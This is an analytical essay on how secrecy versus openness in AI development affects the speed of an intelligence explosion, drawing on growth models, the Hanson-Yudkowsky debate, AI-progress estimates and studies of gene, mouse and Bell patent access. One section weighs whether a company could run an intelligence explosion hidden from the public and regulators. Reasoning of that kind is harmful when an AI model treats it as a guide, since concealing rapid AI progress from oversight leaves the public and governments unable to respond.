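The gap Aschenbrenner predicted between closed and open models was slow to appear. According to SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up*, the open model DeepSeek V3 matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, six months after his essay. In 2025 a forum post, *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027"…*, criticised forecasters for leaving out open models. It said his prediction was "not holding up well so far", because the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open models were only about a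 year behind.

A commenter on the post made a more damaging point. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, were much like the breakthrough Aschenbrenner had expected. The commenter wrote that other developers had copied the technique within a few months, in some cases for less than $5,000. The cheap versions were narrow; one small model, after about $4,500 of extra training, could compete with frontier models at school mathematics but was very poor at everything else. Even so, the technique had spread quickly.

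The *Scorecard*, which its author drafted with substantial help from Claude, gave the forecast its only "Wrong" in June 2026 and put the leading Chinese models three to six months behind. A reader objected that open models were still far behind and that investors clearly believed closed companies had a lasting advantage. The author replied that a company can always be first without being able to stop others from catching up a few months later. He would change the grade to "Open" if the gap exceeded about 18 months for two model generations in a row.

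The strongest models are still closed, as Aschenbrenner expected. He also predicted that their lead would widen a great deal, but there is little sign of that so far. He was right that a secret method is worth more the longer it stays secret, but he seems to have overestimated how long methods would stay secret.

Even a short lead might be enough, however. One of the people behind *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, replied under the post that a year is so long during an intelligence explosion that "it means irrelevance". If research ran ten times faster, a one-year lead would amount to ten years of progress at the old rate. The post's author said he had seen no serious attempt to defend this claim, and the reply was that it depends on how fast AI takes off. A small lead would therefore matter a great deal in a fast intelligence explosion, but it is not evidence that one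 will happen.

### Whether a company could do it in secret

A company with a short lead might protect it by running an intelligence explosion in secret. Its best model could be worth more as a researcher than as a product. The company might also fear theft, new regulation or a government takeover, or expect rivals to spend more once they found out. A government might want secrecy too, if it saw the technology as a military advantage.

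A company could keep its best models for its own research and still have customers, by selling weaker models or giving a few industries limited access to stronger ones. It needs those customers because their use of a model shows it what to improve, and because the economic case for closed development depends on the profit they bring in.

A secret AI project would also need capital, and investors like to see a growing number of users. OpenAI raised $40 billion in 2025 with one of the most popular products in the world. Nobody knows what an intelligence explosion would cost, but if it cost between $10 billion and $100 billion, it would be in the range of projects that private investors have funded before. Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell built the Gorgon gas project in Australia for about $54 billion without direct government money. Their investors knew what gas was worth, but investors in a secret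 AI project would have to take much more on trust.

Hiring would be harder as well, because talented people like to work on something well known. A larger staff also makes a leak more likely. Both problems shrink if AI systems do most of the research, since the company then needs fewer new people and fewer of them have to know about the work. If word did get out, the public might take it for hype, having already heard so many large claims about AI.

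Companies can't hide data centres, which are visible from space, but they are already building them openly, and an outsider can't easily tell whether the computers inside are serving customers or doing research. Most of the construction would come before the explosion began. If the explosion then took only a few months, the public might not understand what had happened until it was over. It would be harder to keep it secret from foreign intelligence services, which gives a government less reason to ask for secrecy.

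The answers about hiring and leaks both assume that AI can already replace most researchers. That may be true once an intelligence explosion is well under way, but until then a company needs a large human staff, who have friends at other companies and can leave for a better offer. Also, if several companies are close together and progress is fairly smooth, none is likely to have much that the others lack, and one that withdrew its best models would lose sales to those that didn't. A secret intelligence explosion therefore looks somewhat unlikely, though still plausible.

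Partial secrecy is easier to imagine. A company could keep selling good models while its own researchers used a better one for several months. Half of those who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer expected this. The public would then be comparing open models with products weaker than the company's best model.

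## The case that open and closed development advance together

Ray Kurzweil expected open and closed development to continue alongside each other. In his 2010 reply to Keith Curtis, he also said that the persistence of proprietary software needed explaining. Curtis answered that its persistence did not show that it had merit.

Curtis has a point. A firm may keep paying for a poor program because ten years of its records are in a format that no other program reads well. Still, many customers who could have had a free program went on paying for a proprietary one, and it's hard to believe all of them were unable to switch. Neither argument has much bearing on the speed of progress, though. A program can be profitable while adding little to progress, and open and closed development can coexist without helping each other. For them to advance together, each has to supply something the other would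 be slow to produce.

### Open layers in a closed product

One version of Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, runs on the user's computer. It reads the user's files, sends text to a model on OpenAI's computers, and carries out the commands the model returns. OpenAI publishes the source code of this program under a licence that lets anyone use, change and sell it, but keeps secret the weights of its frontier models and the data and code it used to train them.

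Closed models are also built on open software. OpenAI announced in 2020 that it would standardise on PyTorch, a framework developed at Facebook. In 2021 OpenAI published Triton, a language for writing fast programs for graphics chips, which PyTorch now uses. Nvidia's software for programming its chips, however, is largely proprietary.

OpenAI has a reason to open the program that runs on the user's computer, because the program needs a model and OpenAI sells access to models. Like the mining company in Bostrom's example, it owns something that becomes more valuable when other people use the invention. Publishing the code also lets users inspect a program that can change their files, and lets outsiders fix its faults. Rivals can adapt the program to their own models, but this does OpenAI little harm because the model is much harder to build. By contrast, if OpenAI published the weights of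 its best model, other companies could sell access to the same model.

Companies have a different reason to share tools such as PyTorch. Bostrom notes that many open-source projects now serve as joint research ventures in which large companies split the cost of developing what they all need. Customers don't choose a chatbot for the framework behind it, so a company loses few of them by helping to improve a framework that its competitors use. Similarly, the Android operating system is open source, but phone manufacturers typically sell it bundled with proprietary programs.

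Closed companies benefit because they don't have to write every tool themselves, and open projects benefit from the work of well-paid engineers. But companies tend to open the layers where they lose least by sharing, and these may not be the layers where sharing would help research most. It is also hard to say how much the open layers speed up a company as rich as OpenAI, which could have paid for its own framework.

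### Whether more openness would speed research

If the present mixture of open and closed development works, a more open one might work faster. Bostrom argues that this depends on how far ahead one looks and on who decides to be more open.

Publishing existing research would let more people use it immediately. In 2017, Bostrom expected only a small gain from this because so much AI research was already public. Over a period long enough for companies to do new research, openness also affects how much they spend on it.

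Bostrom gave no general answer about the effect of a rule that pushes every developer to be more open, because such a rule would reduce both wasted effort and the incentive to invest. Nobody has the numbers needed to tell which effect is larger. For example, if companies waste a fifth of their research on duplication, a rule that ended the waste would speed up research as long as total spending fell by less than a fifth.

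Bostrom was more optimistic about a single laboratory that chooses to be more open than its commercial interest suggests. Other companies can use what it publishes, and because they can still keep their own findings secret, they have much the same reason to invest as before. He pointed to universities, which depend less on monopoly profits than companies do and have a strong culture of sharing.

But he assumed that the money the laboratory gives up would otherwise have gone on consumption that has no effect on technology. This fits a philanthropist who would have spent the money on luxuries, but it fits OpenAI or Anthropic much less well, because a frontier company that loses sales has less to spend on computers and researchers for its next model. The optimistic conclusion is therefore more reliable for universities and charities than for the companies closest to a singularity.

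Bostrom's best guess was that voluntary openness speeds progress, especially in theory and methods of production, as opposed to products that compete directly with commercial ones. He also suggested, without evidence that it happens in AI, that contributors to open projects might add whatever improves the current version and miss better designs that need a patient search. If so, a field benefits from having some organisations that work differently.

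Overall, Bostrom did not expect marginal increases in openness to have more than "a modest influence on the speed of AI development". This supports the view that the mix of open and closed development matters less than either camp believes, but only for small changes. When he wrote, so much research was already published that a little more openness added little. Switching from ten closed laboratories to ten open ones would be a far bigger change. Now that companies say less about their best models, rivals may also learn more from a single published method than they would have in 2017.

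### When free inventions crowd out paid ones

Bostrom was cautious about voluntary openness mainly because of Saint-Paul's growth model. *Growth Effects of Non Proprietary Innovation* (Saint-Paul, 2002) describes an economy that grows by inventing new products. Companies invent some of them, hold a monopoly on each and sell it above cost. Philanthropists invent the rest and give the designs away, so competition pushes the price down to the cost of production. Every existing product makes the next one easier to invent, which keeps growth going.

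In the model, philanthropists' inventions can eventually slow growth, even though they take no labour away from anything else. Their products are cheaper, so people spend less on proprietary ones, which lowers profits and leads companies to do less research. At first the total number of inventions still rises. But as free products become a larger share of the economy, the loss of company research can outweigh the philanthropists' inventions, and growth settles at a lower rate than before.

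Let m be the price of a proprietary product divided by its cost. Saint-Paul found that a small amount of philanthropy can raise long-run growth only if

m + m^(−m/(m−1)) > 2.

For a markup of 50%, m is 1.5 and the left side is about 1.80, so philanthropy lowers growth. For a markup of 80%, the left side is about 2.07, so philanthropy may raise growth, provided people are patient enough. The threshold is between 70% and 80%. Saint-Paul considered markups below 70% reasonable and concluded that philanthropy always reduces long-run growth at those markups.

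In one of his examples, the markup is about 43% and the number of products grows by 1% a year without philanthropists. With one philanthropist for every thousand other workers, growth falls to about 0.96%. With one for every hundred, companies eventually stop inventing, and growth drops to 0.07%. This last result is hard to believe, because programmers have given away an enormous amount of software since the 1980s and software companies still do research.

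A more serious problem for this question is that the model leaves out secrecy. In the model, a proprietary product makes later inventions easier by exactly as much as a free one does, as if every company published its designs and charged for using them. People who favour open development object mainly to secret findings, which teach outsiders little or nothing. If Saint-Paul had included secrecy, free inventions would have looked better, because losing a secret invention would set other researchers back less than losing a published one.

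He also left out three things that would make free inventions look worse. Philanthropists may design products to suit themselves instead of customers. They may spend their own time, or hire talented people, on work that keeps that talent from companies. They may also make a free version of something a company already sells, which takes the company's customers without adding a new product. Companies avoid duplicating free products when they can, because a product that already has a free version earns less.

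The last objection applies much more to some kinds of AI openness than to others. A free chatbot competes with ChatGPT for the same users, but a published method for training models more cheaply lowers costs for everyone, including OpenAI. So the model gives some reason to worry about free copies of commercial products, but very little to worry about published research.

### Whether improvements spread between projects

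Open and closed projects will keep pace only if one project's improvements are useful to the rest. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about this in blog posts in late 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools unusually good at improving one another. It might sell a few minor patents, but it keeps its main improvements for its own toolmakers until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

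The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart led a skilled team with that aim. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, decades before most people used any of them. Yet it never became extraordinarily productive, even at improving its own tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson thought that a few more key insights would not have saved it, because good tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

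Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak because people used the tools to make better tools, but the people stayed the same. An AI that improved its own intelligence would be better at making the next improvement. He also expected most of these improvements to stay inside the AI that made them.

Yudkowsky's reason was that AI systems differed too much. If two AIs see an apple for the first time and each forms its own concept of it, their thoughts are in effect in different languages, even if both run the same program. Exchanging knowledge between AIs with different designs would be even harder. He observed that people who wrote a new AI program in 2008 might use a public database of examples, but they found it easier to redo the learning from raw data than to buy ready-made knowledge and plug it in. He expected the same barrier to apply to improvements in code. A new general algorithm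 might be worth selling, but he thought that AIs able to understand and use one would already be very sophisticated.

Hanson replied in a post called "Shared AI Wins" that new technologies first appear in a "dizzying variety of styles" and later settle on a common design, as cars did after the early steam-powered ones. He argued that the designs Yudkowsky had seen at conferences varied so much because they came from visionaries and academics, who have little reason to make their work compatible. Commercial developers try much harder to share standards and code. Once they did so in AI, he expected that groups that pooled their improvements would usually beat loners who started from scratch.

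Behind this was a disagreement about what makes an AI capable. Hanson distinguished a system's architecture, its basic design, from its content, the many smaller things it has learned or that people have put into it. If progress comes mostly from content, and developers share a common architecture, one project seems unlikely to get far ahead. But if progress comes from a few deep insights into architecture, one project might find them first. Hanson calculated that even twenty insights, each making a system twice as effective, would make it only about a million times more effective, which he thought nowhere near enough for an AI to take over the world. He also saw little sign in past AI research of so many powerful insights coming close together.

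In the comments, Yudkowsky asked whether a growing baby gets raw data or data its parents have prepared. He pictured an AI that started with even less built-in knowledge than a baby and learned the rest. Hanson answered that babies inherit a lot of information about what to pay attention to, and that adults then teach them much more. He said an AI would likewise have to absorb large parts of what humanity already knows.

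### How the predictions fared with language models

Hanson was right that designs would converge. Most large language models now use the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers described in 2017. Because the models are similar, a method that improves one company's model will often improve another's after some adjustment. Yudkowsky had expected improvements to stay within the project that made them if AI projects remained as incompatible as they were in 2008, but the projects have since become more compatible.

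Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about exchanging knowledge directly. Engineers can sometimes combine the abilities of two models by averaging their weights, but this generally works only if both began as copies of the same model. The volunteers who improved LLaMA could combine their changes because they had all started from it. Two separately trained models store knowledge in different arrangements, so averaging their weights usually ruins both. Companies mostly train each new generation from scratch on much of the same text, as Yudkowsky would have predicted.

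Distillation can get around this barrier because it needs only a model's written answers, not its weights. Ordinary language thus partly serves as the common language that Yudkowsky thought AIs would need. Distillation is still far from merging two minds, since the second model learns only from what the first one writes.

Hanson and Yudkowsky were each partly right about what AIs learn from. Language models absorb a huge amount of human knowledge, as Hanson said they must. But Hanson admired Cyc, a project whose staff entered facts and rules by hand, and he called it "pure fantasy" to think that feeding raw data into the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence. The models that succeeded have a fairly simple architecture and learn from largely unorganised text, which is much closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind.

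The spread of methods matters most to the race between open and closed projects, and Hanson's prediction has done better on that point. A company can easily use another's improvement if their designs are similar, but it first has to learn what the improvement is, and Hanson expected that to happen through leaks. He thought that farming and industry had left competitors more equal than earlier great changes mainly because information had begun to leak more easily.

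His prediction has also been tested only while people do most of the research and carry ideas between companies. Yudkowsky was writing about an AI that uses each improvement to find the next one. Even if every improvement eventually leaked, a company with such an AI could stay ahead by making new improvements faster than competitors could copy the old ones.

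## How secrecy changes the speed of research in a growth model

Secrecy makes companies repeat one another's work, but it may also bring in money for more research. Nobody can weigh these effects against each other without knowing how much a given amount of extra research speeds up progress. Economists usually tackle this with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = c·L^λ·A^φ

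Here A is the stock of knowledge, dA/dt is the speed at which it grows, L is the amount of research effort, and c is a constant.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. Researchers working on the same problems at the same time often duplicate one another's findings, which pushes λ below 1. If λ is 0.5, a field needs four times as many researchers to progress twice as fast.

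The exponent φ (phi) measures how much existing knowledge helps researchers add more. If φ is 0, existing knowledge makes no difference. If φ is negative, each researcher adds less as knowledge grows, because the easy discoveries have already been made. A fixed number of researchers can keep knowledge growing by the same percentage every year only if φ is 1. If φ is between 0 and 1, existing knowledge helps, but not enough to sustain that growth rate. With φ = 0.7, for example, doubling the stock of knowledge lets the same researchers add only about 1.6 times as much each year, so the stock grows by a smaller percentage.

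Most evidence puts φ below 1. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found research effort rising and research productivity falling in every area they examined. The density of computer chips has kept doubling about every two years, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

### How well anyone knows the exponents

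Published estimates of λ and φ vary widely. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier estimates of λ from 0.10 to 0.56, many of them based on patent counts, and of φ from 0.1 to 1.44. For the economy as a whole, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes a λ of 0.75, and its figure for diminishing returns implies a φ of about −1.4.

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. A patent count and the productivity of a whole economy can grow at very different rates, so they give different exponents. Research effort is also hard to define. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) ask whether a study of chess programs should count only the people who work on the best ones or everyone in the world who writes game-playing software. Bloom and his colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light but gave up because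 electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to it.

Erdil and colleagues also report that often no measure of effort explains a field's progress significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect. Research obviously does have an effect, so this mostly reflects poor data. Any value of λ or φ is therefore a rough guess, and a conclusion is more reliable if it holds for many values.

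### Adding secrecy to the equation

Jones's equation treats all researchers as one group that shares everything. The following extension to closed companies is only an illustration. It is not based on a published study, and it uses round numbers rather than measurements.

Suppose M companies each employ 1/M of a field's researchers. A company that learns nothing from the others advances at (1/M)^λ times the speed of an open field. If all the companies pooled their findings, they would have M^λ times as many as one company alone. With five companies and λ = 0.5, that is only about 2.2 times as many, because the companies would have found many of the same things.

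Each company therefore misses M^λ − 1 times as much as it finds itself. Let a share s of this reach it anyway, through papers, departing employees or copied products. Finally, let secrecy multiply the money for research, and with it the effort, by g. The speed of a typical company relative to a fully open field is then

v = (g/M)^λ·[1 + s(M^λ − 1)].

With five companies, λ = 0.5 and no extra money (g = 1), v is 0.45 if nothing leaks, so the closed field moves at less than half the speed of the open one. If half of the missing findings leak, v rises to 0.72. If secrecy also doubles the money for research, v is 1.02, and the closed field is slightly faster than the open one.

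The break-even value of g in this example is about 1.9, so a rule that made all five companies publish would speed up research unless it led them to cut their research by nearly half.

This figure depends much more on leaks than on λ. It stays between about 1.7 and 2.2 for any λ between 0 and 1, because heavy duplication makes secrecy less harmful but also makes extra money less useful. With no leaks, the companies need five times the money, since each must have as many researchers as the whole open field. They need 2.9 times the money if a quarter of the missing findings leak, and 1.3 times if three quarters do. Closed development is therefore much easier to defend in an industry where most findings leak.

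In a field that is growing fast, a v of 0.72 amounts to a short delay. In the long run, the closed field lags by the time it takes to increase its research effort 1.9-fold. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a growth rate for staff at frontier AI companies that works out at about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, the delay is about nine months. If research effort grew by only 4.3% a year, its average rate from 1930 to 2015 according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the same amount of secrecy would cause a delay of about fifteen years.

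### When AI supplies the effort

So far L has depended on how many people the companies hire. Once AI systems do the research, better AI means more effort. Suppose that doubling A lets the same computers do the work of twice as many researchers. L is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = v·C·A^(λ+φ),

where C is a new constant. Everything now depends on whether λ + φ is more than 1. If it is, each doubling of A takes less time than the one before, and the times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. If λ + φ is exactly 1, A grows by the same percentage every year. If it is less, AI still helps, but growth slows down as discoveries get harder.

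Secrecy changes v, but v is not part of the exponent. A closed field with a constant v therefore goes through the same stages as an open one but takes 1/v times as long to reach each.

In two example cases, λ is 0.5 and A initially grows at a rate of 50% a year in the open field. In the first case, φ is 0.7, so λ + φ is 1.2. In the second, φ is 0.3, so the sum is 0.8. The closed field has five companies, half of the missing findings get through, and there is no extra money.

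| Years until A has grown | Open, λ + φ = 1.2 | Closed, λ + φ = 1.2 | Open, λ + φ = 0.8 | Closed, λ + φ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-fold | 5 | 6.9 | 10 | 13.8 |
| 1,024-fold | 7.5 | 10.4 | 30 | 41.5 |
| without limit | 10 | 13.8 | never | never |

Above the threshold, secrecy delays the explosion by nearly four years. If secrecy also doubled research funding, the explosion would come a few months earlier than with open research. Below the threshold, there is no explosion, no matter how freely researchers share their findings or how much one-off funding they get.

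Just above the threshold, the delay caused by secrecy can matter as much in practice as preventing a singularity altogether. With λ + φ = 1.02, the open field would take 100 years to reach one and the closed field 138.

Chan and colleagues point out that AI progress must eventually run into physical limits, and that some problems have to be solved in sequence, no matter how many researchers there are. The last row of the table is therefore better read as the date by which progress has become too fast for people to follow.

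### How secrecy could decide the matter

The result that secrecy only causes a delay depends on v staying constant. Torvalds claims that hidden knowledge stops accumulating. In the model, this would mean that secrecy lowers φ, which could prevent the explosion.

For this to happen, missing findings must do more harm as the field advances. Suppose each discovery builds on several earlier ones, and the number it needs goes up by one whenever knowledge grows tenfold. If half of the findings a company would otherwise miss leak to it, each of the five companies holds about 72% of what the field has found. With every tenfold increase in knowledge, a company's chance of having all the pieces for a given discovery then falls to 72% of what it was, which is equivalent to lowering φ by 0.14. In the case above the threshold, λ + φ drops from 1.2 to 1.06, and the explosion comes after about 46 years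 instead of 14. If nothing leaks, each company holds only 45% of the findings, φ falls by 0.35, and the explosion never comes.

So Torvalds could be right only if discoveries come to depend on more and more separate findings. If every discovery needed three earlier findings, a company would lose the same proportion of its opportunities at every stage, which would lower v but not change φ. A company can also rediscover a missing finding when it needs one, although that takes time. The published estimates of φ don't settle this, because they don't compare open fields with closed ones.

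Defenders of closed development can make a similar argument in the other direction. If secrecy brings in relatively more money as AI gets better, g is not constant either. Suppose the funding advantage doubles whenever knowledge grows tenfold. With λ = 0.5, this adds 0.15 to the exponent, so a field with λ + φ = 0.9 would explode only if it were closed. A company whose AI can do most office work may well earn far more by keeping it to itself than OpenAI earned from an early chatbot. But competition between five such companies could push prices down and keep the advantage small.

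Delayed leaks are less dangerous than either of these. A finding that arrives a year late is worth less in a fast-moving field, because the field has found so much more in the meantime. If findings grow 50% a year, a 50% share that arrives a year late is worth about as much as an immediate 30% share, and v falls from 0.72 to 0.61. As growth speeds up, late findings become almost worthless. Even then v can't fall below 0.45, its value when nothing leaks, so the closed field still reaches the explosion, taking at most about 2.2 times as long as the open one.

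Real companies also differ in size, which favors closed development. If one company had half of all the researchers, its own v would start at 0.85 instead of 0.72, because it would have less to learn from the rest. Only one company has to reach an intelligence explosion, so the speed of the largest may matter more than the average. A single closed company that employed all the researchers would be as fast as an open field, if it could coordinate them.

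### What the published models find

Most published models of an intelligence explosion use Jones's equation to test whether AI research is above the threshold. They usually express the condition as r > 1, where r = λ/(1 − φ). When φ is below 1, this is equivalent to λ + φ > 1. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains how researchers infer this from past progress. If the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the effort put into them, the returns may be high enough for progress to keep accelerating once better algorithms themselves supply the effort.

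In March 2025, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Tadepalli gives its range for r as 1 to 4 and collects several later and earlier estimates:

| What the study measured | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision, Davidson and Houlden (2025) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
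| Computer vision, Ho and Whitfill (2025) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models, Ho and Whitfill (2025) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Efficiency of AI models, mainly when running | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The chess estimate comes from Erdil and colleagues, and the last estimate is Tadepalli's own. All but one of the ranges include 1, so the evidence is consistent with an explosion but doesn't show that it would happen.

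Chan and colleagues estimated how fast AI progress might accelerate by averaging Ho and Whitfill's results for three areas of AI research, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a φ of about −0.01. With those values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. That initial doubling time reflects the pace of today's industry, so it already includes any slowdown from current secrecy.

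A λ of 1.40 is suspicious, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of research. Computing power was growing quickly over the same years, and Chan and colleagues warn that some of the gains attributed to research may have come from bigger computers. That would make the estimate of r too high.

These numbers are also hard to apply to closed companies, because much of what economists know about the returns to AI research comes from work that other people could read. Ho and Whitfill measured effort by counting people who published papers, and the chess study followed Stockfish, an open-source program. If Torvalds is right, r would be lower in a field where outsiders couldn't read the work.

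Tadepalli also objects to treating all research effort as interchangeable. In the standard model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work a given computer does on those tasks. Both have to improve fast enough. If AI becomes more efficient but can't take on new tasks, the work left to people limits the pace of research. If it takes on new tasks without becoming more efficient, the company has to spread the same computers over more work.

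Growth is fast enough if the return is at least 1. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for the range of tasks, well above that threshold, and 1.07 for efficiency, just above it. An explosion happened in 49% of 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs. Tadepalli says this is not the probability of an explosion, since the inputs only cover the published evidence.

Neither of Tadepalli's conditions includes the constant that secrecy would change, so in this model too, a steady loss of speed delays an explosion without preventing one. But the efficiency return is so close to 1 that if secrecy cut it by a tenth, to about 0.96, the explosion would not happen.

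### When computing power is scarce

These models mostly leave out the computing power needed for experiments, without which even a million AI researchers may be unable to test their ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that the threshold depends on whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. If it can, λ + φ still has to be more than 1. If thinking and experiments are strong complements, φ alone has to be more than 1. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

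Whitfill and Wu used the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to test whether computing power and researchers can replace each other. As computing became cheaper relative to wages, the companies used much more of it per employee, which suggests that one can replace the other. But the largest models were growing too, so an experiment close to full size became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw computing power, researchers were of almost no use without more experiments. We can't tell from their data which version is right, because they had only 27 observations and assumed that research always used a third as much computing power as training.

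If experiments are the bottleneck, the case for sharing is stronger in one respect, because five companies that run the same failed experiment waste computing power, their scarcest resource. Money also matters more because it buys chips. But with a fixed stock of computers, neither sharing nor a one-off increase in funding would produce a runaway feedback loop.

Progress could still become very fast. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* describes a version of the economists' formula in which computing and thinking are fairly weak complements. In that version, unlimited AI researchers could raise the pace of progress to at most about thirty times today's. At that speed, ten years of progress would take four months. This would count as an intelligence explosion under Chan and colleagues' definition, even though growth never becomes infinite. Secrecy would again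 affect how fast it went.

Epoch AI raises limits on parallel work as an objection to the conventional model. If each step has to wait for the last one, extra researchers soon stop helping and λ falls towards 0. An explosion then becomes less likely for everyone, but secrecy also slows research less, because each company already has all the researchers it can use. With λ = 0.1 in the five-company example, v is 0.93 without any extra money.

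An explosion that spreads beyond software would depend on more than AI companies. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two feedback loops: discoveries in one area of research help others, and a richer economy pays for more research. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of research elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years. Secrecy would probably weaken the loop between areas of research, since a chip designer can't use a method that an AI company hides. It could strengthen the economic loop, but only if companies put the extra profit back into research.

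## What secrecy and sharing did to the pace of earlier technologies

The growth model used round numbers for what a field loses when its members hide their findings. Economists have measured similar losses in genetics, electronics and wartime engineering. Most of their studies compare findings that somebody controlled with similar findings that anyone could use, and then count the follow-on research. The kind of control differed a great deal from case to case:

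| Case | Could outsiders read the finding? | Could they use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Celera's human genes, 2001–2003 | Yes, on Celera's terms | Academics could; companies needed a licence to sell anything based on it |
| Patented human genes | Yes, in the patent | Companies needed permission |
| DuPont's engineered mice, until the late 1990s | Yes, in scientific papers | Only with a costly licence and yearly reports |
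| Bell's patents before 1956 | Yes, in the patent | Only if Bell agreed, usually for a royalty |
| Inventions under US wartime secrecy orders | No | No, apart from the government |
| Unpublished AI training methods today | No | Only if they find the method themselves |

Of the historical cases, only the secrecy orders kept other researchers from learning of a discovery. AI companies now do the same with their best training methods. In the other cases, people could read about a discovery but had to pay, ask or accept conditions before using it.

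### Contracts and patents on human genes

Sequencing a gene means reading the order of the chemical letters in its DNA. A public project to sequence all human genes began in 1990, and from 1996 its laboratories had to post new sequences online within 24 hours. In 1998 a new company, Celera, set out to sequence all the genes in three years. It released a draft in 2001 and then stopped sequencing. By 2003 the public project had resequenced the genes Celera had covered, which made those sequences free for everyone.

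In the meantime Celera sold access to its data. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year, although they knew the same data would be free by 2003. Academics could use the data for non-commercial research but could not pass it on, and anyone who wanted to sell a product based on it had to negotiate a licence.

In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2010), the economist Heidi Williams compared 1,682 genes that only the company Celera had sequenced with 2,851 that the public Human Genome Project sequenced in the same year. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers linking each Celera gene to a disease or other trait, compared with 2.1 for each public gene. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3.0% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the public ones.

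Celera's terms caused only part of this difference. The public project had started with genes that doctors already cared about, so Celera's genes were less promising to begin with. After adjusting for how much scientists had published about each gene before it was sequenced, Williams estimated that Celera's terms reduced follow-on research and products by 20 to 30%.

She also made a cleaner comparison, between the 1,047 Celera genes that the public project reached in 2002 and the other 635, which it reached in 2003. Earlier interest in a gene did not predict which group it fell into. New papers on the later group soon appeared at the same rate as papers on the earlier one, but knowledge about the later genes stayed behind. The results fit a simple lag, in which an extra year under Celera's terms set research back by a year and nobody later made up the loss.

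In the growth model, a lag like this would delay an explosion without preventing it. But Williams followed the genes only until 2009 and counted the first round of follow-on research, not the later work that would have built on it.

Patents seem to have done much less harm. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, matched the genes named in successful and unsuccessful patent applications with later research and commercial investment. Patented genes had looked more valuable even before they were patented, so simply comparing them with all other genes would have been misleading. Sampat and Williams used two methods to avoid this problem. One relied on some patent examiners being more lenient than others, so that an application's success is partly luck. On average, gene patents had no important effect on follow-on research.

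Both studies are about human genes, so the difference probably comes from the kind of control. A patent discloses the sequence, and owners rarely sue academics. Celera's customers had to accept its terms before seeing the data, and Williams spoke to a scientist who wasn't sure whether those terms let her share it with her own graduate students. A company with an idea for a diagnostic test also had to describe it to Celera, which developed its own products and might have copied the idea. Arrow had described this problem from the side of the seller, who can't show a buyer an idea without giving it away.

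### What happened when owners had to share

Two other studies look at owners who gave up some control over existing technology. In the 1990s DuPont controlled two important techniques for engineering laboratory mice, one of which produced mice prone to cancer. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, made agreements with DuPont that eased academic use of both. According to the American Economic Association, the agreements replaced researchers' costly licences and annual reports to DuPont with a one-page form and a small fee. NIH's *OncoMouse® Agreement* still allowed DuPont to earn money from commercial uses.

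*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) compared research on these mice with research on engineered mice that the agreements did not cover. Williams cites a 2008 draft in which citations to papers on the newly accessible mice rose by 20 to 40% relative to the others. More new researchers entered the field, and they explored a wider range of questions. One would expect this if high costs mainly put off people who want to try something that may well fail. One of Curtis's readers worried that sharing would send everyone down the same dead end. Sharing a tool had the opposite effect here, though a shared tool leaves researchers freer than a shared program does.

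Murray and colleagues also found no decline in the number of new kinds of mice scientists made once access became cheap. This suggests that cheap access didn't discourage academics, whose pay from universities and public grants doesn't depend on licence sales. It is little evidence of whether a company like DuPont would have paid to develop the next technique.

The largest case is Bell, which ran most of the American telephone system and owned Bell Labs, where the transistor was invented. In 1956 Bell settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license its nearly 8,000 existing patents royalty-free. The economist Martin Watzinger and his co-authors compared later citations to these patents with citations to similar patents from other companies. They found that other companies' follow-on inventions increased by about 17% in the first five years, and that young and small companies accounted for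 most of the increase.

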